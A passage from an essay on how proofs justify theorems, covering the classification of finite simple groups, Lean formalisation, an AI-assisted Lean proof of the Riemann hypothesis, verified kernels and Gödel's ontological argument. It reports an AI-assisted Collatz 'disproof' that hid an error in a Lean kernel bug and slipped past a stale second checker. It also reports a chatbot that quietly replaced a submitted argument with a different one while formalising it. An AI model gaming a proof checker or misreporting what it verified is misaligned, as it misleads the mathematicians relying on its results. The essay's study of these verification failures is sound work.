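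Feit's 1983 forecast was right about the most important point, since no error led to a new simple group, but he was too optimistic about the repairs. Classifying the quasithin groups took more than a thousand pages, and the fault in the 1986 proof could not be fixed on the spot.

### Why one slip did not ruin the proof

Even small risks of error add up over a long proof. If each of the classification's 15,000 pages had one chance in 1,000 of containing a mistake, and a single mistake invalidated the proof, the chance that the proof is sound would be about three in ten million. By this reasoning, long proofs should usually fail, and the classification, as the longest, should almost certainly have failed.

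The calculation was right that the published proof contained slips, but its assumption that one slip ruins the whole proof was wrong. If each of the 34 noteworthy problems had independently had a one in ten chance of making the classification false, the classification would have had about a 3% chance (0.9^34) of surviving them all. Since it did survive, such problems are probably fatal much less often than that, at least in this part of mathematics.

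Avigad raises such a calculation as a problem for the standard view, and adds that leaving steps out of a published proof makes the problem worse, because readers have even less to check. He answers that mathematicians divide a proof into lemmas that readers can check separately, rather than working through it as one long chain. They also reach important results by more than one route, reuse the same methods and theorems in many places, and compare general claims with cases they already know. The classification shows some of these habits much more than others.

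Dividing the proof into parts clearly helped. Later papers use the Unbalanced Group Theorem but not its proof, so the team could replace the proof without changing anything that relied on the theorem. Nie and colleagues measured the dependencies in their own formalisation. The last theorem they proved rests on 30,298 definitions and theorems, not counting those in Lean's main library. The longest chain of dependencies has 458 links, but for half of the items the longest chain beneath them has at most two. Most parts therefore need little context to check. This makes errors easier to find and repair, though it does not reduce the number of places where they can occur.

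A second proof also provides some redundancy. Group theorists had begun this "second-generation" proof by the early 1980s, to correct local errors and shorten the argument with later ideas. By 2021 they had published eight of about eleven planned volumes. They expect the whole proof to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages, plus some background results. People read these volumes closely. In their list of corrections, last updated in 2022, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 mathematicians by name for finding errors, including Thompson. But the second proof grew out of the first, and some of the same people worked on both, so both could contain the same unnoticed error.

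Reuse of the theorem did less to expose errors. Mathematicians apply the classification in number theory, geometry and combinatorics, but a false step in the proof of a true theorem never makes an application wrong. The 1986 error therefore went unnoticed through forty years of use, much as the one in Voevodsky's motivic lemma had for years.

Comparison with known cases protects against only one kind of mistake. If a lemma wrongly ruled out a configuration that occurs in the Monster, somebody would probably notice, because mathematicians know that the Monster exists. But no known case would contradict a lemma that wrongly ruled out a configuration occurring only in an undiscovered group. This second kind of mistake was the one that could have made the classification false, and Thompson's reply to Goldschmidt shows that Thompson had little confidence in finding such a group by searching.

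The classification therefore supports the empirical account less strongly than it first appears. As the account predicts, the proof had many gaps, but they could be repaired and the theorem was true. However, the tests that experts could run on examples were weakest where the theorem was most likely to be wrong. Their confidence rested largely on Gorenstein's argument that many people had worked through the same material from different directions. Those people were reading and writing proofs, even if the proofs were faulty.

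### What an informal proof stands for

Philosophers disagree about how an informal proof can justify a theorem when it leaves out so much. Jody Azzouni holds that an informal proof indicates a formal derivation. Mathematicians would stop regarding an argument as a successful proof if they learned that no formal derivation could reproduce it. In his view, they don't need to be able to write the derivation, and rely instead on "inference packages", familiar ways of reasoning that let them skip the formal detail.

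Hamami, who defends the standard view, gives a more definite account of the skipped steps. As Avigad summarises it, mathematicians learn patterns and procedures of inference along with theorems. A trained reader uses these procedures to expand each step of a proof into smaller steps, and those into smaller ones, until each is an application of something already proved. If this is correct, translating a proof into a derivation is routine for anyone with the right training.

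Yehuda Rav rejects the standard view, and others, including Brendan Larvor, have criticised it or raised concerns about it. Rav points out that a published proof usually states that one thing follows from another without showing why. The reader has to work out the reason by understanding what the terms mean, and Rav thinks no formal system can capture that understanding. Michael Detlefsen adds that mathematicians can usually see that a proof is rigorous long before anyone formalises it, if anyone ever does, so rigour and formalisation may be independent. Avigad replies that if they were independent, it would be a mystery why mathematics can be formalised whenever people try.

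His reply is stronger after October 2026, because the whole classification has now been formalized in Lean. It was an unusually hard test, since the proof was scattered over half a century of papers that often used different definitions. Nie and colleagues also report that their program resolved most of the problems it found in the literature without human help. For example, one book defined a type of subgroup by requiring a condition to hold for every subgroup of a certain kind, while another required it for only one. The program proved that the two definitions agree and continued.

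Yet the work was less uniform than "routine translation" suggests. One eight-page section took about 4,000 lines of Lean and another took more than 73,000. The misprinted definition also supports Rav. The program could not get past it by following the text as written, and a person corrected it by understanding what the proof needed. Hamami could answer that a misprint is just a mistake in the text. The 1986 proof is harder for him to explain, because even patient translation could not have turned a false assertion into a derivation.

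DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, think both sides have overlooked the question of which of the many formal proofs a theorem can have corresponds to a given informal proof. On what they call the thin reading of the standard view, a correct informal proof requires only that some derivation of the theorem exists. On the thick reading, it requires a derivation that represents the theorem properly and follows the steps of that particular proof.

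DeDeo and Duede illustrate the difference with a flawed version of Euclid's argument about primes. Suppose *N* is the largest prime. Multiply all the whole numbers up to *N* and add 1. No number from 2 to *N* divides the result, so the result is a larger prime, which is a contradiction. The mistake is to infer that the result is prime. For *N* = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Euclid needed only a prime factor of the result, here 11. Lean contains a correct proof that there is no largest prime, but this doesn't make the flawed argument a proof. The thin reading does not distinguish the two arguments, so they conclude that the standard view needs the thick one.

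The Unbalanced Group Theorem is a real example of the same difference. It now has a derivation, but by a different route from the argument published in 1986. On the thick reading, that argument was never a proof, and the classification had no proof while it depended on it. If mathematicians were still justified in believing the classification before 2026, the reason cannot have been a derivation matching their published proof, because none existed. A defender of the standard view can say that they were justified to a lesser degree, since thousands of pages did correspond to derivations and only a few did not. That seems reasonable, but it means accepting that informal proofs give strong evidence rather than the certainty a derivation would give.

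Deciding whether a formal proof matches an informal one takes evidence. DeDeo and Duede suggest comparing the structure of the two, tracing how people produced one from the other, and seeing whether either helps to explain the other. Axiom's agents started from a plan based on 139 papers and books, which is evidence of the second kind. The errors they found are also evidence, since agents that ignored the published arguments would be unlikely to have found so many mistakes in them.

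The formal statement must also mean what mathematicians think it means. DeDeo and Duede mention an early formalisation in Isabelle of a theorem about primes, in which nothing satisfied the faulty definition of "prime". The theorem held only because any statement is true of every member of an empty collection. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, points out that one can inspect the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem quickly, because it involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality. By contrast, just stating the classification requires defining the groups of Lie type and all 26 sporadic groups, and a program that checks the steps of a proof does not check whether those definitions are right.

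Reuse can help here. Guu connected Axiom's definition of the Monster to a separate Lean library, in which the Monster appears as the symmetry group of a structure from mathematical physics. The two libraries described a key algebra, which has 196,884 dimensions, in different coordinates, so connecting them required a proof that one could convert between the coordinates without changing the products. This proof would probably have failed if either library had defined the wrong object. Guu warns, however, that such a proof does not by itself show that the connection expresses the intended mathematics, and that somebody has to check again whenever either library changes. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), which describes the other library, illustrates the need for caution. After a report from an outside reviewer, a check of the library found 97 items that Lean had accepted even though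 they assumed the existence of things the library itself proves cannot exist. None was a main theorem, and all are now labelled as not to be cited.

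## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis: accepted before it was understood

The Riemann hypothesis had a formal proof before it had a written one, whereas the classification had a written proof, though a faulty one, for decades before anyone formalised it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and a four-page note, but no paper in which a mathematician could follow the argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

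In the note, Alpöge says that the proof came together late the previous Sunday night. He had also generated a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. He thought it would be inappropriate to publish this version, so he released only the Lean code.

Alpöge did not yet fully understand the proof. He had chosen the general approach, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of the part of number theory used in the later stages. He intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

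The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. These give information about the primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7, much as the zeta function does about all primes.

### The outline of the argument

Readers of the code soon worked out its overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three stages.

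1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to *x* and subtract the part one would expect. Show that the remainder stays below *x* raised to a power barely above 1/2, throughout long stretches of numbers from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), where *Y* can be as large as you like.
2. Suppose that some zero had a real part greater than 1/2. It would push the remainder above this limit somewhere in one of those stretches, which stage 1 rules out. So there is no such zero.
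3. Apart from the easy zeros at the negative even numbers, zeros come in pairs. If one has real part β, its partner has real part 1 − β. Since none has a real part greater than 1/2, none has a real part less than 1/2 either.

Stages 2 and 3 use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in stage 1. Alpöge says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for related zeta functions. Stepanov's method relies on something like repeated roots of a polynomial, which have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating repeated roots with a chain of about √*x* constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

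### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained what it means to say that a theorem "was checked in Lean". In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recommends asking four questions, especially if an AI wrote the code. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a mistake in the kernel? In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers answer these questions one by one.

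Buzzard illustrates the first question with a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the maintainers used a statement that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.) Any number theorist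 can check a statement this short, but it is only right if Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems when Loeffler and Stoll developed the theory of zeta and L-functions and proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet's about primes.

The second question is mostly about computing power. To compile the code, Lean has to process every file and build the complete derivation without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not make any claims about the code until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Within a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled his code and obtained the same file of raw proof data.

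Code can compile and still prove something other than what it seems to prove. For example, an author could redefine a key term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that the final theorem only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. To check for this, the maintainers wrote the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the final theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical.

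An author could also slip in an extra axiom. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice.

### How a kernel works, and how it can fail

The fourth question concerns the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each step. Lean treats a proof as an object and the statement it proves as the type of that object, somewhat as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if *p* then *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. Applying this function is Mac Lane's rule of inference, and the kernel checks that the input is a proof of *p*. His other rule, replacement, works the same way, since a proof that something holds for every number is a function that takes any number and returns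 a proof for that number.

The kernel checks the finished proof from scratch, so the separate programs that people or AI systems use to construct it don't need to be reliable. Claude found much of the argument, and Alpöge could not have explained all of it, but neither fact affects the check.

Some mathematicians distrust Lean because it is based on type theory instead of the more familiar set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that both were responses to a paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901, about the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. The axioms of set theory prevent anyone from forming this set, while in type theory describing it is a grammatical error. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory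 with additional axioms about very large sets.

But the kernel is a computer program, and programs have bugs. Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published on 25 July 2026. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

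The disproof was worthless because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, which Lean's creator wrote a week later, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and the disproof hid an error there (de Moura, 2026). Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the bug would have let people prove any statement. The developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

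More worryingly, the false disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and contained an unrelated bug that Bailey's project had just fixed. The disproof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that the kernel skipped. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

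Two checkers protect against errors only if they do not fail on the same proof, and the same is true of several readers of a paper. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, suggested that a backup checker fails when the kernel does, and wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed.

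Two days later de Moura had a partial answer. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can catch errors that the first one misses, but people had gone looking for these bugs, so they are not examples of a checker catching a false proof in ordinary use.

The better solution was to prove that a checker is correct. Breitner's first design, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026), had to justify every step in a simpler system based on set theory, which made it too slow for practical use. His later version, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his supervision.

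de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains what the proof establishes. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret all of them in set theory so that the theorems come out true. The result depends on set theory being consistent, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect. It also does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. For this reason Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Any mistake in the surrounding software is unlikely to occur in both languages.

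Strictly speaking, this is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could pass because of this only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted con-leche's correctness proof and con-leche also happened to have a fault that let this particular proof through. De Moura and Breitner also have empirical grounds for confidence. Breitner reports that 36 checkers now take part in a shared collection of tests, and researchers use AI to attack them. He has not yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

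Alpöge's proof passed the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers that outsiders wrote in different languages. The maintainers ran the checks on exported proof data, which cannot execute hidden code. Rubinstein separately ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on, and it found no errors.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge predicted that other people would simplify the proof, probably at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The final theorems are exactly the same. Rubinstein finished checking the short edition the next day, after six kernels had accepted it.

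*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), by Axiom Math, had already extended the method to zeta functions for certain larger number systems. Unlike Alpöge's code, this proof assumes three published results. Lean has checked only that the new theorems follow from them, so the check would not detect an error in the published proofs.

Explaining the proof to human readers takes longer. On 22 November, the day after mathematicians certified the theorem, the most detailed readable explanation was Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof for the ordinary zeta function, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, roughly stage 1 above. Proving that inequality is the hard part, and the guide only reduces the inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

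### A proof that people had read for months

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that it was "all human, with no AI". The number theorist Brian Conrad had studied the draft closely for months and given extensive feedback, and it looked good so far. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the proof, but after Alpöge's announcement he thought it better to publish the current version.

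The draft was 940 pages long. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added a note about eight hours later, after several people had told him about problems they had found using different AI models.

A reported problem may be repairable, as most of those in the classification were. Conrad was also helping to improve a draft, not certifying a finished proof. Still, Masullo's draft had received much more attention than referees give most papers. Conrad is a leading expert who took his time, and Vakil trusted his judgement. If the problems are real, they are further evidence that careful expert reading can miss serious errors in a long argument. The people who certified Alpöge's proof did not have to judge any of its steps and finished in a day.

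OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers the month before, in October, allows a rougher comparison. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. By the time Buzzard wrote his post, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had come with Lean code.

This is weak evidence that formal checking prevents errors. Even if Lean made no difference, all three retracted papers would come from the 55% without code about one time in six by chance. The three also share an error, so they are closer to one event than to three. Papers that haven't been retracted may still be wrong, because many may not have had a careful reader yet.

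The Lean code also did not always cover a paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebraic problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations.

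### Whether it is the right theorem

Checking that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what mathematicians intended was easy, because Mathlib already contained the definitions. But Buzzard describes a recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that first needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Properly reading the statement of the classification of finite simple groups means reading about 5,600 lines, and he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups.

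Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification's formal statement is correct is that Axiom managed to prove it. The theorem says that its list of groups is complete, so if somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The argument does not work for every mistake. If the definition of "finite simple group" were too narrow, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a proof would not be evidence that the statement was correct.

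Disproofs carry the same risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten old problems, each with a Lean proof. One was a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, that a group of a certain kind is completely determined by its von Neumann algebra, an algebraic structure built from the group. A counterexample consists of two different groups of that kind with the same algebra. If the Lean code defined the kind of group too loosely, the proof could be correct but concern groups that the conjecture doesn't cover. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the Lean proofs did not mean that all ten results proved what OpenAI said they proved, although things looked good so far.

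Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable 5 without internet access, and reported solutions to five of them within a day, including Connes's conjecture. The two AI systems found different arguments for at least most of the five. A second argument makes it less likely that the conclusion depends on a mistake in reasoning, but it would not help if both systems had misread the conjecture in the same way.

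When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can also replace the argument with a different one without telling anyone. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write up the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's approval of that proof was therefore no evidence that the argument they had submitted was correct.

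Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof for one of the company's major results. The result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the flow can "blow up", or become infinitely violent after a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a certain function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest result in the Lean code uses *m* + 5. The Lean result is therefore slightly weaker, and its proof adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different estimates by substantially different arguments.

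Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They are concerned that somebody might rely on one of the paper's lemmas because "Lean checked the paper", when Lean checked a different lemma. As with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the main theorem has a derivation that does not follow the published argument.

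Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out only a method that works for every text, so it is still possible to compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as they did.

Torres points out that Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof, so only the formal statement needed checking. The problem will return when people rely on readable accounts such as Rubinstein's. If one of these contains a mistake, the theorem will still be true, but readers will have learned a faulty argument for it.

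### What is missing without understanding

Many mathematicians want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. William Thurston made this point in 1994 about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof and arose because people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

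Yehuda Rav took the idea further with a thought experiment, retold by Weatherall and Wolfson, about an oracle that can determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while they look for proofs, and with an oracle they would have no reason to look. Seidel, for example, might never have discovered uniform convergence if he could have used an oracle to learn that Cauchy's theorem was false.

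As Weatherall and Wolfson summarise it, Rav's argument also assumes that automated theorem provers cannot have new ideas. That assumption now looks wrong. By Alpöge's account, Claude suggested the long chain of theta lifts, and other people are already using the method that contains it. Unlike an oracle, which would only have returned "true", Alpöge's code contains a full argument, though people have to extract it.

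The Fields medallist Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that solutions to the equations for a frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force, which came with a readable paper. The same result for the Navier–Stokes equations ranked second because its strategy was clear but its paper still needed a lot of work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

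Tao (2026) had raised a similar worry in September, warning that an AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way that spoiled it as a source of further advances. The problem was valuable mainly for what mathematicians might learn by solving it. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, and either answer would change little about what they do.

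The evidence on this is mixed so far. OpenAI's October results included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would have been severe exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted simpler and simpler proofs over the following weeks. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one in conversation with an OpenAI model, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. People can evidently digest at least some AI proofs quickly. But three pages of fairly classical mathematics are much easier to learn than an argument that draws on most of modern number theory.

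The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on one of the ten problems that OpenAI solved in August. Mowshowitz quotes him as presuming that the new proof was correct because it came with a Lean version. The proof was short, and Yuen expected to check the calculations in perhaps an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought of trying that approach.

Weatherall and Wolfson generalize such complaints. They define a proof's "epistemic value" as its ability to do what mathematicians want proofs to do, which includes helping them understand a subject and develop new methods. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for this, because a correct derivation may teach nobody anything and some incorrect attempts at proofs have been exceptionally valuable. Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula would be a good candidate for such an attempt, since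 it failed for some solids but still led mathematicians to the right conditions. They conclude that generating correct proofs is not, by itself, a contribution to mathematics.

They also explain why good informal proofs can nearly always be formalised. Logicians designed their formal systems to capture the arguments mathematicians already accepted. On this view, formal systems get their authority from successful mathematical practice, and the existence of a derivation is not what justifies mathematicians in believing a theorem.

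A defender of the formal account can accept most of this and reply that it has nothing to do with reliability. Weatherall and Wolfson say they are not mainly concerned with what justifies belief in a theorem. Someone who uses the Riemann hypothesis in another proof needs to know only that it is true. Hales, who led the formal proof of a theorem about packing spheres, says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, Alpöge's code is better than most published papers, even though no one has read all of it.

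The reply fits how mathematicians behaved in November. Nobody can go through 17 million lines step by step, so the proof does not meet Kenny Easwaran's transferability condition. The maintainers accepted it anyway, and they did not have to trust Alpöge or Claude, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the whole check. Readers of a published record of a Miller–Rabin test, by contrast, have to trust its author. Perhaps experts never needed to follow every step, as long as they did not have to take the author's word for any of them.

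Reliability still depends on understanding in one place, the statement of the theorem. The maintainers could say that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis only because number theorists had examined Mathlib's statement of it and knew what the correct statement was. If a theorem took thousands of lines to state, someone would have to understand those lines before anyone could say it had been proved.

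## Gödel's argument for God: formal proof outside mathematics

Long before proof assistants existed, philosophers hoped to settle questions about God and morality the way Euclid settled questions about triangles. The best-known attempt is Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), which consists largely of numbered definitions, axioms and propositions. Spinoza defines a substance as something that exists in itself and that we can conceive without the concept of anything else. He also takes it as an axiom that knowledge of an effect depends on knowledge of its cause. He concludes that nothing else can produce a substance. If something did, we could know the substance only through its cause, so it would not fit the definition.

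This argument is shorter than the proof about odd numbers, but much easier to doubt. People knew that willow bark relieves pain long before they knew why. Spinoza could answer that he meant complete knowledge, which includes knowledge of causes. But his definition is about conceiving a thing and his axiom is about knowing it, and he assumes that what is true of one is true of the other. A few propositions later he concludes that God necessarily exists.

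Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted an artificial language so exact that a mistake in reasoning would be as easy to find as a mistake in addition. Two philosophers who disagreed could then say "Calculemus" ("Let us calculate"). Proof assistants now provide such a language for arguments that people can translate into it. In 2013 two computer scientists used one to check Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

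### Gödel's axioms

The argument is by Kurt Gödel, who had ended Hilbert's hope of settling every mathematical question. It is an "ontological" argument, one that tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God alone. Anselm of Canterbury argued this way in the eleventh century for a being "than which no greater can be conceived", and René Descartes did so in the seventeenth for a being with all perfections. Leibniz noticed that Descartes had assumed such a being was possible, and tried to prove that it was. According to Inference's *goedel the third degree*, Gödel became interested in the subject by thinking about Leibniz's attempt.

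Gödel's notes began to circulate in the early 1970s, along with a slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott. Both rely on the idea of a "positive" property, which Gödel hardly explains. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, list Scott's five axioms:

1. For every property, either the property or its negation is positive, but not both.
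2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive. (A God-like being is one that has every positive property.)
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The last axiom needs two definitions. An *essence* of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

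The proof is easier to follow in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. The proof has five steps.

1. Every positive property is one that something could have. Suppose nothing could have it. Then there could be no exception to the rule "whatever has this property also lacks it", so the property would necessarily imply its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation would be positive too, which axiom 1 forbids.
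2. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.
3. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Such a being has only positive properties, because if it had one that was not positive, the negation would be positive and it would have to have that as well. By axiom 4 the same properties are positive in every possible world, so any God-like being in any world has them all.
4. If there is a God-like being, there must be one. By axiom 5 it has necessary existence, so something in every possible world has its essence, which is being God-like.
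5. By step 2, some possible world contains a God-like being. By step 4, applied in that world, every possible world contains one, including ours.

### What the computers found

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo first wrote out Scott's version in detail by hand. Two automatic provers, LEO-II and Satallax, then found proofs of the theorems, and the researchers also formalised the argument in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle. This work showed that Scott's argument is valid, and another program, Nitpick, confirmed that its axioms do not contradict each other. The argument also works with weaker assumptions than philosophers had thought necessary. Step 5 depends on a rule about which worlds are possible from which others, and a fairly weak rule is enough: if another world is possible from ours, ours is possible from that world.

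Gödel's own version did worse, because its assumptions contradict each other. His definition of an essence leaves out the requirement that the thing must have the property, which commentators believe was a slip. A property that nothing could have, such as being different from itself, necessarily implies every property, by the same reasoning as in step 1. Under Gödel's wording, it is therefore an essence of everything. For anything to have necessary existence, something would then have to be different from itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is positive by axiom 5, so by step 1 something could have it.

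Gödel's axioms would therefore also prove that there is no God. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that nobody noticed the contradiction until LEO-II found it in 2013, although the argument had been popular for some forty years. It then took them a long time to understand what the program had done. Scott had removed the contradiction decades earlier by adding the missing requirement, apparently without knowing that the contradiction was there.

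Scott's version has its own awkward consequence, which is that everything true is necessarily true. Philosophers call this modal collapse. Jordan Howard Sobel derived it by hand in 1987, and the computers later confirmed it. If it is raining in Vienna, a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains in Vienna, and the axioms cover even contrived properties like this one. Because being God-like is an essence, it necessarily implies this property too. Since there is a God-like being in every possible world, it is raining in Vienna in every possible world.

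Later versions avoid the collapse by changing the axioms or the definitions. C. Anthony Anderson, for example, allows cases where neither a property nor its negation is positive. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor compared Anderson's version with Melvin Fitting's in *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) and found them closely related, although they look quite different. A simplified argument in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) drops some of the premises and also avoids the collapse. Logicians were still working on the problem in August 2026, when *Demodalising Gödel's God* appeared.

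### Why a valid proof changed few minds

There is no sign that these results converted many atheists, or that the contradiction in Gödel's notes troubled many believers. Computers have checked every step of Scott's argument, but that did not settle the dispute about God, which was never about the steps. Readers of a valid argument can either accept its conclusion or reject an axiom. Someone confident that there is no God will reject an axiom, and there are plenty of reasons to choose from. For example, being exactly 170 centimetres tall does not seem positive, and neither does being any other height. Axiom 3 is more suspicious still, because together with step 1 it guarantees that one being can have all the positive properties, which Leibniz had tried to prove.

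The axioms also put few limits on what "positive" can mean. If there were only one possible world, so that nothing could have been different, "positive" could mean "true of a certain pebble". For any property, the pebble has either that property or its negation, so axiom 1 holds. The other four axioms hold as well, and the God-like being is the pebble. Nobody reads the argument this way, but the formal proof doesn't exclude it. A believer needs further premises about goodness or power to show that Gödel's God-like being is worth worshipping.

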